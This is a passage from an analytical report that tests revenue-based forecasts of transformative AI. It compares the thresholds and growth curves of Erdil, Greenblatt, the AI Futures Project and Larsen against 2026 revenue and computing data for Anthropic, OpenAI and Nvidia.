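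These shares are close to Greenblatt's 10%, but they depend heavily on the minority of users who value AI most. The median user in March 2026 would have given up AI for about $11 a month, less than a tenth of the average. If everyone had valued it at the median, the surplus would have been about $16 billion, only slightly more than the companies' revenue. The average is the right figure for calculating a total, but a survey measures it poorly when a minority of respondents affect it so much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cap valuations at $500, although 12% of respondents refused that sum, so the surplus could be larger than they estimate. The offers were also hypothetical, and people may answer differently when no money changes hands.

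A bigger difficulty is that the survey covered chatbot users rather than employers. Three-quarters of those surveyed had no paid subscription, and a person using a free chatbot keeps all the value they get from it. A business replacing staff with AI knows exactly what those staff cost and would still gain if it paid half that amount for the AI. The consumer figures are therefore a poor guide to what AI companies could charge for doing a worker's full job, which depends far more on the number of competing sellers and the cost of computing.

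The capture share can also change. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which continues the survey, puts US consumer surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, up 58% in a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew more than fivefold over a similar period. Much of that revenue comes from businesses, so the two series don't cover the same customers. But if AI companies are capturing a growing share of the value they create, their revenue is growing faster than the usefulness of AI.

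### Transformative AI without huge revenue

Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks a company that achieved AGI would quickly reach annual revenue of $1 trillion, then $10 trillion, then $100 trillion. Even if he is right, revenue could lag behind AGI, and a forecaster relying on revenue would not know AGI had been achieved until revenue caught up.

Companies use new models themselves before they sell them. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the model's listed date of April 7, according to a note in the AI Futures Project's August update. Six weeks hardly matters to a forecast measured in years, but a developer could keep an Automated Coder internal for longer, because its most profitable use might be to speed up the developer's own research. Any computing power used for that would not be available to customers. Tom's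 Hardware reported that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, most of the company's computing power already goes to research and development.

A developer might also hold a model back because it judged the model too dangerous to sell, or because competitors could train their own models on its responses. Anthropic has already had to cut off customers who were probably doing this with Claude. Holding a model back is expensive, though. Epoch AI describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for computing power, and computing power makes better AI. A company that refused to sell its best model would have to persuade investors to fund the next one without that revenue.

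Shortages of computing power could keep revenue low even if the developer wanted to sell as much as possible. A system can meet the AI Futures Project's definition of TED-AI even if half the country's AI computing power is only enough for it to do a tenth of the US remote jobs it is capable of doing. On Erdil's figures, that tenth pays about $700 billion a year. If the developer captured 10% of that, its revenue would be $70 billion, which is less than OpenAI and Anthropic already earn. With so little to sell, the developer would not need to undercut anyone, so its revenue would probably be nearer $700 billion. Either way, TED-AI could exist while revenue from remote work was far below Greenblatt's $2 trillion.

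Low revenue is therefore weak evidence against AC or SAR, which could arrive and matter a great deal inside one company. It is stronger evidence against Greenblatt's GDP milestone, because AI cannot account for 20% of the US economy without being used across much of it, although customers may get some of that value for free.

### Huge revenue without transformative AI

Critics of Larsen's argument pointed out that Walmart has annual revenue of about $700 billion and Toyota about $330 billion, and neither is anywhere near AGI. Both are well above his lower figure of $100 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of Walmart's revenue goes to its suppliers for goods that people would otherwise have bought elsewhere, while customers pay AI companies for work that a machine has done. But some of the money spent on AI also comes out of budgets for other software and services, and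 Greenblatt allows that AI revenue may displace other revenue without adding much value.

AI companies can also raise their revenue without improving their models. They can move computing power from research to serving customers, or charge more for each unit of it, and the AI Futures Project says its revenue method doesn't account for either. Above all, they can find more customers. Epoch AI thinks revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if model progress stopped tomorrow, because many businesses haven't yet adopted existing models. It estimates that if benchmark scores and revenue both grow quickly until August 2027, and the two leading developers pass $300 billion a year in revenue, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if capabilities never improve again.

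On Epoch AI's estimate, wide adoption of models from 2027 could create a trillion-dollar industry without any AI that could do every remote job. That would be close to the worldwide equivalent of Greenblatt's $600 billion, and half of his threshold for full remote work automation, so the lower thresholds may be too low to mark transformative AI.

Kokotajlo originally argued that $10 trillion in revenue would be much harder to explain without transformative AI. To earn a tenth of world GDP, a company would have to sell its AI to almost every industry, and an AI that still lacked some important human ability couldn't do the work that required that ability. One commenter objected that much skilled manual labour might still be beyond AI at that point.

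Another participant in the discussion replied that the world already spends around $10 trillion on fields like engineering, medicine and law. An AI that was excellent at those but poor at writing comedy or improving other AIs could in principle earn that much. AI slightly better than today's might also earn that much after spreading through the economy for another decade.

Kokotajlo agreed, and narrowed his claim to the next few years. He argued that if Anthropic or OpenAI reached $10 trillion in revenue by 2029, slightly improved versions of current AI could not be the cause, because companies would not have had time to build products around them, reorganise whole industries and drive slower competitors out of business. An AI that could step into a professional's job would depend much less on these changes. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it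 would have to grow almost 150-fold in a little over three years. Reaching $10 trillion that fast would be much better evidence of new capabilities than reaching it in 2036.

The strength of that evidence still depends on prices. The critic who thought near-current systems could earn $10 trillion assumed an AI company with no competitors, which could charge almost as much as the professionals it replaced. At those prices, $10 trillion would pay for only half of the world's remote work, by Erdil's estimate, and the AI might be incapable of the other half. If competition limited AI companies to capturing 10% of the value of the work, the same revenue would mean that AI was doing work worth $100 trillion, five times the wage bill for all remote work.

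## Whether revenue growth will hold, slow or speed up

Two forecasters who start from the same revenue and the same threshold can get dates decades apart if they disagree about how fast revenue will grow. In April 2025, Erdil drew three curves through Nvidia's revenue. The AI Futures Project has since added a fourth, which ties revenue to what AI can do.

### Four growth curves

Under exponential growth, every doubling of revenue takes the same time. Under linear growth, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, because the growth rate halves every time revenue doubles. Erdil thought the AI industry would most plausibly follow a curve between these two, with the growth rate falling by about 30% per doubling.

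Suppose revenue doubles in the first year and needs to double seven times in all, which multiplies it by 128. That is roughly how far Nvidia was from Erdil's threshold of $20 trillion. Constant growth gets there in seven years. If the growth rate falls by 30% per doubling, each doubling takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before, and the wait is

1 + 1.43 + 2.04 + 2.92 + 4.16 + 5.95 + 8.50 = 26 years

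The last doubling alone takes up a third of that time. The table gives the same sum for other rates of slowdown.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Four doublings (16x) | Seven doublings (128x) |
|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 4 years | 7 years |
| 10% | 4.7 years | 9.8 years |
| 20% | 5.8 years | 15.1 years |
| 30% (Erdil) | 7.4 years | 26 years |
| 50% (linear) | 15 years | 127 years |

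These figures are evidence against Erdil's claim that any real slowdown would put remote work automation decades away. If the growth rate falls by 10% per doubling, automation arrives less than three years later than it would under constant growth. The growth rate has to fall by about 25% per doubling before seven doublings take 20 years, so his conclusion depends more on the size of the slowdown than he acknowledged.

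Erdil's evidence for a slowdown was that Nvidia's growth had been linear since early 2023, with annualised revenue rising by about $20 billion every quarter. At that pace, revenue would take centuries to reach $20 trillion, which Erdil himself considered too pessimistic. Over the year to October 2026, Nvidia's annualised revenue rose by about $235 billion, nearly three times the old pace. It is less clear whether Nvidia is on Erdil's middle curve. If its revenue had been doubling yearly in early 2025 and had then followed that curve, it would have grown about 1.8x over the past year. It grew 2.0x, a difference too small to rule the curve out.

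The developers' revenue should be a clearer test, because it is growing faster. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 5.6x over the past year, which is about 2.5 doublings. If growth slowed from that rate along Erdil's middle curve, seven doublings would take about ten years instead of 26. Growth would drop to 4.1x in the first year, 2.2x in the second and 1.8x in the third. By late 2028 it should be obvious whether the developers are on this curve or still growing at a constant rate. Their growth was speeding up until early 2026.

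The fourth curve makes revenue a function of capability rather than time. For its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project compared the leading developer's revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, or

revenue = present revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

The best models have been gaining about 15 points a year, so this formula implies revenue will grow 10x a year. If progress slowed to 10 points a year, perhaps because companies were building data centres more slowly, revenue would grow 4.6x a year. If AI began to automate AI research and progress rose to 20 points a year, revenue would grow more than 21x a year. A curve based only on time can't account for either effect.

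The forecasters nevertheless used 5–7x a year as their median estimate of the current growth rate. They expected Anthropic's growth to slow soon, even though it had been about 10x a year for several years. They also knew that revenue depends on more than capability, and that it might not grow exponentially with ECI even if everything else stayed fixed. If ECI rises 15 points a year, growth of 5–7x a year means that revenue grows tenfold with every 18 to 21 points or so, instead of every 15.

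Another reason to choose a lower figure is that growth of 10x a year matches Anthropic's record, but Anthropic has not always been the leading developer. A series running from OpenAI's annualised revenue of $2 billion at the end of 2023 to Anthropic's $65 billion at the end of July 2026 would have grown only about 3.9x a year. At 15 points a year, revenue would grow tenfold for every 26 points.

The fit also cannot show that capability drives revenue. If ECI rises steadily, any other steadily rising quantity, such as the number of businesses that have tried AI, would fit the revenue data equally well. Revenue data can distinguish the two explanations only when progress in capability speeds up or slows down.

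### How fast other companies have grown

Forecasters who expect a slowdown usually point to the history of other companies. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (October 2025) looked for US companies in the past fifty years that had grown as fast as OpenAI. Four had gone from less than $1 billion in revenue to more than $10 billion in three years: Google, Uber, the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. Only Google went on to reach $100 billion, and none of the others had passed $40 billion.

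OpenAI expected $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and projected growth of 2.3x in 2026, 2x in 2027 and 1.6x in 2028, which would take it to about $100 billion. Epoch AI found no company that had grown from around $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. Tesla and Meta were the fastest US companies, at seven years, and Nvidia, Apple and Amazon each took eight. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took five. The US companies' median growth rate over this range was 1.3x a year. At that rate, revenue takes almost nine years to grow tenfold.

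Very few companies with revenue above $10 billion have even doubled it in a year. Epoch AI found that Nvidia had done so twice, and Gilead Sciences and Cheniere once each. Gilead had a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere benefited from a spike in gas prices. Revenue at both companies levelled off and fell over the next two years. Epoch AI relied largely on chatbots to find these examples and checked some of them by hand, so it may have missed others.

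Commenters on Larsen's argument for short timelines added two examples of fast revenue growth from the pandemic. Zoom's revenue briefly doubled every quarter when it was already above $1 billion a year, and Moderna's grew 2.5x in one quarter of 2021 from $7 billion a year. Growth at both companies then collapsed. Another commenter replied that the pandemic had caused a surge in demand for video calls and vaccines, while Anthropic had grown faster from a higher starting point without a similar shock. Nvidia has kept doubling its revenue each year from well above $100 billion, but its customers are buying chips for AI, so it isn't independent evidence that growth this fast can last.

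Anthropic has already broken the pattern. If its fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third-quarter revenue, it will make $50 billion in 2026, 11 times its 2025 revenue. In 2025, even its ambitious projections were only $15.2 billion for 2026, $38.9 billion for 2027 and $70 billion for 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. By the third quarter of 2026, its annualized revenue was almost what it had projected for 2028.

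OpenAI has also projected that its growth will slow. Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, calculated that OpenAI's revenue would reach $1.4 trillion in 2029 if it kept growing 3.2x a year. OpenAI was projecting $100 billion or $125 billion, which implied growth of only about 1.5x a year. Anthropic's example is a reason not to rely heavily on such projections. Companies have reason to be cautious with figures that investors will hold them to, and their managers have no special knowledge of revenue three years ahead.

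Erdil looks instead at a whole industry, the internet. Worldwide revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. After the dotcom boom ended in 2000, growth slowed tenfold. Erdil estimates that revenue, adjusted for inflation, has doubled at most twice since then.

The internet grew fast for ten years and then slowed abruptly, whereas growth on Erdil's middle curve fades by a fixed percentage with each doubling. Someone fitting a curve to the data in 1999 would have had little warning of the slowdown. OpenAI's revenue went through a smaller break of this kind around the end of 2023. Epoch AI tested for such breaks by fitting one curve with a constant growth rate and another whose rate could change once, but this method can only find a break that has already happened.

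If AI followed the internet's path exactly, generative AI revenue would keep growing fast until it reached $800 billion, the level at which the internet slowed. That is a little more than two doublings from its mid-2026 level. But there is no obvious reason for AI to slow at the same revenue. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's model, one participant pointed out that base rates taken literally would rule out transformative AI forever, because no company's revenue has ever grown to the size of the world economy.

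### Why AI companies might be different

A company that makes one successful product usually grows quickly until most of the people who want it have it. But AI companies replace their main product with a better one every few months. The same discussion included the argument that these replacements could keep revenue growing quickly, and that growth above 2x a year at revenue of around $100 billion would be a sign of real progress towards transformative AI.

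Anthropic's customers move to new models quickly. Grandhi reports that models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. This shows that Anthropic would lose customers if it stopped releasing better models, but it doesn't show that better models caused the growth. A carmaker also gets most of its revenue from recent models, even if its sales aren't growing.

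Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Total revenue grew about twelvefold over a similar period, so most of the growth came from existing customers using Claude more. Single-product companies that stop growing have usually run out of new customers, but Anthropic doesn't yet depend on new customers for growth.

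Spending per customer has limits too. If a business spends the equivalent of 1% of its payroll on Claude, and that spending grows ninefold twice, it reaches 81% of payroll. Few businesses would pay that much unless AI was doing a large part of their employees' work.

An estimate by Epoch AI shows how better models could raise the limit on revenue. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's products would make all remote-compatible work 10% more productive, that this work made up about 20% of a $110 trillion world economy, and that OpenAI would capture 10% of the gain. That gives $220 billion a year. Epoch AI calls these inputs speculative, and was estimating only what OpenAI might earn within three years. With the other inputs unchanged, a model that made this work 50% more productive could earn $1.1 trillion a year. Revenue could then keep growing quickly for as long as new models kept raising productivity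 by large amounts.

Anthropic's weaker third quarter might fit this explanation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He expects growth to pick up again with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released near the end of the quarter. If he is right, Anthropic's revenue depends on the quality of its latest model, but partly because customers switch between developers.

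### Computing power and what it earns

AI companies cannot sell more work than their chips can do. A company's revenue is its computing power multiplied by the revenue it earns per unit of computing power. If computing power triples in a year and revenue per unit doubles, revenue grows sixfold.

In 2025 Erdil thought that revenue was growing only because computing power was, since his figure for yearly revenue per H100-equivalent chip had stayed at about $10,000 while models improved enormously. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* reports that OpenAI's computing power grew 9.5x from 2023 to 2025, or about 3x a year, and that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said revenue was growing in proportion.

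Anthropic's accounts look very different. The table shows its revenue per dollar spent on computing and infrastructure, including spending on both research and serving customers. Some of the quarterly figures come from subtracting one reported total from another.

| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.40 |
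| April–June 2025 | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.57 |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.68 |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | $2.9 billion | $0.70 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Revenue per dollar of computing rose fivefold between early 2025 and mid-2026, mostly in just two quarters. Hindustan Times reports that in the second quarter of 2026, revenue was up 1,368% on a year earlier (nearly 15x) and computing costs were up 300% (4x), so revenue per dollar of computing grew almost 3.7x.

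These figures don't directly contradict Erdil's, because he measured revenue per chip across the industry, while Anthropic's accounts give revenue per dollar spent on computing at one company. As computing power gets cheaper, revenue per dollar can rise even if revenue per unit of computing power stays the same. But a fivefold rise in little more than a year is too large for that to be the main explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has also grown much faster over the past year than Nvidia's data centre sales, which suggests that Erdil's flat trend has ended, at least for the largest developers.

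One possible explanation is that Anthropic moved chips from research to serving customers, but it did the opposite. Calculations by Tom's Hardware put the share of computing costs that went on serving customers at no more than 44% in the first half of 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. Revenue per dollar spent on serving customers rose from $1.14 to $6.84. The fourteenfold growth in revenue over that year therefore breaks down as

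3.8 (total computing) × 0.61 (share for customers) × 6.0 (revenue per dollar of serving) = 14

Anthropic's explanation is that it orders computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand surged in 2026, the amount available and its cost were already fixed. The company says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. A surge in demand can fill idle capacity and let a company sell more of its most profitable services, but it can't raise revenue per dollar by 6x every year.

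Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing costs fell to $1.72 in the third quarter. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that the company bought $5 billion of computing power through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. Part of the fall therefore reflects the price Anthropic paid for computing power rather than the revenue that computing power brought in. Even so, computing costs grew by 77% over the quarter, while revenue grew by 47%.

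### What limits computing power

Factories, power stations and data centres take years to build, and their owners want to know who will pay for them. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, an interviewee says that TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, would go bankrupt if it built a factory without a customer and used less than 80% of it. Chip makers therefore have good reason not to expand as fast as AI companies ask.

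Electricity is scarce as well. Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the head of a cloud infrastructure company said all the power available through the end of the year was already taken. AI companies have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and they lose money if they buy too much. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes what happens when they buy too little, as Anthropic did: customers run into usage limits and outages and may leave for a competitor.

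Anthropic's contracts give some idea of how fast its computing power can grow. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that total, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic spent about $22 billion on computing in the year to September 2026, so the contracts alone would roughly triple that spending.

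If Anthropic earned $1.72 for each of those 70.7 billion dollars, as in the latest quarter, its revenue for the year would be about $122 billion, 3.4x the $35 billion of the year before. At the second quarter's $2.08, revenue would grow 4.2x. To grow 5–7x, as the AI Futures Project assumed, Anthropic would have to earn between $2.50 and $3.50 per dollar, and to grow tenfold, $5. An early reply to Larsen's argument estimated that Anthropic's computing power would only about triple each year, so revenue per unit of computing power would also have to more than triple each year for revenue to keep growing tenfold.

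The $70.7 billion is a rough guide rather than a ceiling, because payments don't fall due exactly when the chips come into use, and because Anthropic can buy more computing power at short notice, which it expects to do more of in the near term. Its contract with SpaceX's AI company will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, and after the first months of 2027 either side can end it with 90 days' notice. But computing power rented at short notice already exists, and somebody else would probably have used it, so one developer can grow quickly this way but the whole industry can't.

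Money could also run short. Heninger found that the capital invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was growing 2.2x to 3.5x a year. At that rate, the three companies would absorb the equivalent of more than 60% of US venture capital by mid-2027, and more than all the wealth in the world by 2033. They must therefore pay for future growth mostly out of revenue, and Anthropic has come closer to doing so than Heninger's data suggested. According to Sacra, a company that researches private businesses, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit before its shares went on sale. It can easily pay next year's bills, but paying the full $900.9 billion depends on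 revenue continuing to grow.

### What limits revenue per unit of computing power

Anthropic could raise revenue by using more of its chips to serve customers. At most 27% of its computing costs went to serving customers in the first half of 2026, so moving every chip to that work would have multiplied capacity by about 3.7. The company could do this only once, and it would have to stop developing new models. Models less than six months old bring in most of its revenue, so the gain might not last a year.

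AI companies could also raise prices when demand exceeds supply, but they have mostly limited usage instead. Anthropic has been cutting prices. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. With the same usage but without those cuts, revenue would have grown 52% over the quarter instead of 47%, so the cuts explain little of the slowdown.

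Price cuts need not reduce revenue per unit of computing power if models also become more efficient. Anthropic says it preserved its margins when it cut the price of using its recent models, because each task also took less computing. A company that is short of chips can then sell the capacity this frees. If prices fall at the same rate as the computing needed per task, revenue per chip stays constant, however useful the models become. It rises only if customers will pay more for an hour of a chip's work, which is more likely when a new model can do work that no cheaper model can.

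Competition makes that harder. Grandhi notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up with the best closed ones. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. If competition cut its margin after those costs from 85% to 50%, it would have to charge 30 cents for work that now sells for a dollar. It would need to sell more than three times as much work to keep its revenue the same.

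A developer that can't meet demand has little reason to start such a price war. That could change as AI companies begin using the computing power they have ordered. Anthropic warns investors that its margins may shrink if new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. New chips allow revenue to grow, but they could therefore also reduce what each chip earns.

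## The dates revenue gives, and the argument for short timelines

Four forecasts made in 2025 and early 2026 by extending revenue at a constant growth rate range from the end of 2026 to 2033.

### Four forecasts

Erdil extrapolated Nvidia's revenue, which was running at about $160 billion a year in early 2025 and had to grow about 125-fold to reach his threshold of $20 trillion. He estimated that this would take seven to eight years, which implies growth of about 1.9x a year and puts full remote work automation in 2032 or 2033.

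Greenblatt replied by extrapolating the revenue of AI companies, which he put at about $20 billion for 2025 and tripling every year. At that rate, revenue takes ln(100)/ln(3), or 4.2 years, to grow a hundredfold to $2 trillion. Counting from the middle of 2025 gives late 2029, the date he named. He also calculated when AI would account for 20% of US GDP. For that, US revenue had to grow from $10 billion to $600 billion, which would take 3.7 years, until early or mid-2029. Two-thirds of the $600 billion would be added in the final year, so Greenblatt expected the US economy to be growing by around 10% a year by then.

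The AI Futures Project started from the same $20 billion in December 2025 but assumed it would grow 4.1x a year, and extended the trend to $100 trillion. Larsen, writing in early 2026, extended the revenue of a single company, Anthropic. He rounded its revenue at the end of 2025 to $10 billion and assumed it would keep growing tenfold every year.

| Forecast | Starting value | Yearly growth | Threshold | Multiple needed | Date |
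|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | $160 billion (Nvidia) | 1.9x | $20 trillion | 125 | 2032–33 |
| Greenblatt | $20 billion (AI companies) | 3x | $2 trillion | 100 | Late 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | $20 billion (leading AI companies) | 4.1x | $100 trillion | 5,000 | End of 2031 |
| Larsen | $10 billion (Anthropic) | 10x | $100 billion to $10 trillion | 10 to 1,000 | End of 2026 to end of 2028 |

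Almost all of the gap between Erdil's and Greenblatt's dates comes from how fast their chosen revenue was growing. Erdil's threshold was ten times Greenblatt's, but Nvidia's revenue was also about eight times that of the AI companies, so both revenues had to grow roughly 100-fold to reach their thresholds. With Erdil's growth rate, Greenblatt would have got 7.2 years instead of 4.2.

The difference between Greenblatt's date and the AI Futures Project's comes mostly from the threshold. The project's faster growth rate would have made Greenblatt's date 11 months earlier, but its threshold is 50 times higher, which adds 2.8 years. The project also starts its projection about half a year later.

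Larsen's dates are the earliest because his growth rate is so high. If Anthropic's revenue grew 4.1x a year, the AI Futures Project's rate, it would pass $100 billion in August 2027 and $10 trillion in late 2030.

### The calculation on late-2026 data

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $71 billion on September 30, 2026 to about $81 billion on October 31, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's at $50 billion in early October. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

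The combined total is about $131 billion at the end of October. Using the earlier reports of $70 billion for OpenAI would raise it to $151 billion, but would make the dates only a month or two earlier.

The table below starts from $131 billion. Growth of 4.5x a year is close to the two companies' rate in the third quarter, 3x is Greenblatt's figure, and 2x is roughly Nvidia's recent rate. In the last column, growth starts at 4.5x a year and then slows by 30% per doubling, following Erdil's middle curve.

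| Threshold | 4.5x a year | 3x a year | 2x a year | 4.5x at first, then slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 1.8 years (2028) | 2.5 years (2029) | 3.9 years (2030) | 3.3 years (2030) |
| $20 trillion | 3.3 years (2030) | 4.6 years (2031) | 7.3 years (2034) | 13 years (2040) |
| $100 trillion | 4.4 years (2031) | 6.0 years (2032) | 9.6 years (2036) | 32 years (2058) |

With Greenblatt's threshold of $2 trillion, all four columns give a date between 2028 and 2030, so a forecaster who accepts that threshold can get a short timeline without assuming constant growth. Raising the threshold to $20 trillion delays the date by at most about three years if growth is constant, but by ten if it slows. The share of AI's value that AI companies will capture therefore matters much more to someone who expects a slowdown.

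Growth might already be below 4.5x. The two companies' combined run rate rose by about 8% in October, or 2.6x a year, and all of the increase came from Anthropic. OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was nearly 20% below its own outlook for the quarter. The Hindustan Times article's sources blame much of this shortfall on the weak reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. A month or two is too short to establish a new growth rate, and OpenAI's sales had jumped after the launch of GPT-6 in September. But if growth did start from 2.6x and slowed along the same curve, revenue would take 5.2 years to reach $2 trillion and 21 years to reach $20 trillion.

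Erdil's own series has stayed close to its original path. Nvidia's revenue was running at $463 billion a year in the quarter to October 2026, and at its recent growth rate it would reach $20 trillion in 5.3 years, or early 2032.

### Larsen's argument

Larsen's argument for short timelines has two premises:

1. Anthropic's revenue will keep growing tenfold a year, as it had for three years.
2. The leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives.

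If both premises are true, AGI arrives between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Larsen doubted the first. He thought growth would probably slow, but he didn't know when, and he could imagine it continuing until AGI. He was more comfortable with the second, because revenue tracks what AI does in the real world, whereas he saw no good way to tell what benchmark score or amount of computing power would correspond to AGI.

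The first premise has held up well so far. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026. To reach $100 billion by the end of the year, it would have to grow 11% a month in November and December, and it grew 14% in October. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that investors had cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion, a level Anthropic passed in October.

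However, most of that growth came before August. The run rate was already about $65 billion at the end of July, and its rise to $81 billion over the next three months equals growth of only 2.4x a year. If the customers Anthropic cut off in August supplied 5–7% of the July figure, leaving them out raises the annual rate only to about 3x.

Revenue growth over the next two years would also have to be extraordinary. For the run rate to go from $1 trillion at the end of 2027 to $10 trillion at the end of 2028, Anthropic would have to take in about $3.9 trillion during 2028. PYMNTS gives a revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion for that year. Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be more than three times its own ambitious projection, but its 2028 revenue would have to be about 20 times the target.

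Another consequence, raised in the discussion of Larsen's argument, is that OpenAI could make more money by renting its chips to Anthropic than by using them. OpenAI's projections at the time implied annual revenue of about $250 billion at the end of 2027 and $800 billion a year later, so Anthropic's revenue would be four times OpenAI's and then more than 12 times. Anthropic's computing power wasn't expected to grow nearly that much faster than OpenAI's, so Anthropic would be earning far more from each chip. Similarly, SpaceX's AI company already rents computing power to Anthropic. Deals like these could keep one company growing tenfold for a while after the industry had slowed, but only until it was using most of its rivals' chips.

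Growth of 10x a year can't last long. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue would reach $100 trillion, the size of today's world economy, at the end of 2029. Larsen's argument therefore depends on the trend continuing until shortly before it becomes impossible, unless AGI comes near the bottom of his revenue range.

The second premise has weaker support. Larsen's lower limit only reflects his doubt about AGI in 2026, so revenue contributes nothing to the early end of his forecast. On the upper limit, one commenter asked whether the same reasoning would have made tractors count as AGI for people in the Middle Ages. Most people then worked on the land, so a machine that did farm work would have done a large part of all work. But tractors couldn't do anything else, and people displaced from farms moved into other jobs. In the same way, AI could take over a large part of today's economy while people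 moved into work it couldn't do. This would be a problem for the premise if the change took decades, but it's less of one for Larsen's three years, which would give people little time to find other work.

If the second premise is right, Larsen's conclusion can hold even if revenue growth slows sharply. If Anthropic's revenue only triples each year from $81 billion, it reaches $1 trillion, the middle of his range on a logarithmic scale, in early 2029 and $10 trillion in early 2031. If it only doubles each year, those dates become mid-2030 and late 2033. Short timelines therefore depend less on Anthropic sustaining its record growth than on AGI arriving while the leading company's revenue is still within Larsen's range.

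### Is the argument circular?

Some critics objected to the form of the argument. One compared Anthropic to a puppy that had doubled in size over a few weeks. By the argument's logic, the puppy would keep growing at that rate and soon be larger than any dog in history, and since only a mutant giant could get that big, it must be one. The critic also suggested that similar reasoning about Uber's revenue could show that half the world would soon be driving for Uber.

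Applied to AI, the objection assumes that a company can earn $10 trillion a year only after somebody has built AGI. If so, the chance that Anthropic earns that much by the end of 2028 can't be higher than the chance of AGI by that date. Someone who gives AGI by then a 5% chance must give the revenue at most 5%. Telling this person that Anthropic is on course for $10 trillion won't change their mind, because they already expect growth to slow before it gets there. To convince them that growth won't slow, Larsen would need evidence that AGI is close, and the critic thought Larsen should simply present that evidence.

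Larsen can't easily avoid this problem by weakening the link between revenue and AGI. If a company could earn $10 trillion without AGI, then forecasting that revenue wouldn't assume AGI, but reaching it wouldn't show that AGI had arrived either. The problem is smaller at the lower end of his range. Wide adoption of models only somewhat better than today's might produce $1 trillion in revenue, so a sceptic could accept extrapolating that far. But the sceptic would then have no reason to accept that $1 trillion in revenue means AGI.

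One reply was that people have seen enough dogs to know roughly when puppies stop growing, but AI revenue has no known limit short of the whole economy, because AI could in principle do all the work that people do. The critic agreed that the analogy fails on this point, but still objected to the inference. The reply shows that a sceptic needs a reason to expect growth to stop at any particular level, but it doesn't show that growth will continue. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that every previous fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

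Another reply was that Anthropic's revenue growth measures how fast AI is improving, and that only the word "AGI" makes the argument look circular. Without that word, the claim is that Claude will take over huge parts of the economy in the next couple of years if revenue keeps growing at its current rate. The critic said they had been asking for this change. It makes the argument an ordinary forecast, which isn't circular but still needs a reason to believe that growth will continue.

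Past growth can provide some of that reason, because unlike future revenue it has already happened, and a sceptic can't dismiss it by predicting a slowdown. What matters is whether it was more likely in a world where AGI is close. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI by the end of 2028 a 10% chance. They think growth as fast as in 2026 had a 50% chance of happening if AGI was that close, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. After seeing the growth, they should raise their estimate to

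0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 36%

If they think the growth was equally likely either way, their estimate should stay at 10%.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote in the AI Futures Project's post that AI revenue growing 4x or more in 2026 would point to shorter timelines, and growth of 2x or less to longer ones. Epoch AI put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026. By the end of October it had grown 4.4x, which favours shorter timelines by his test.

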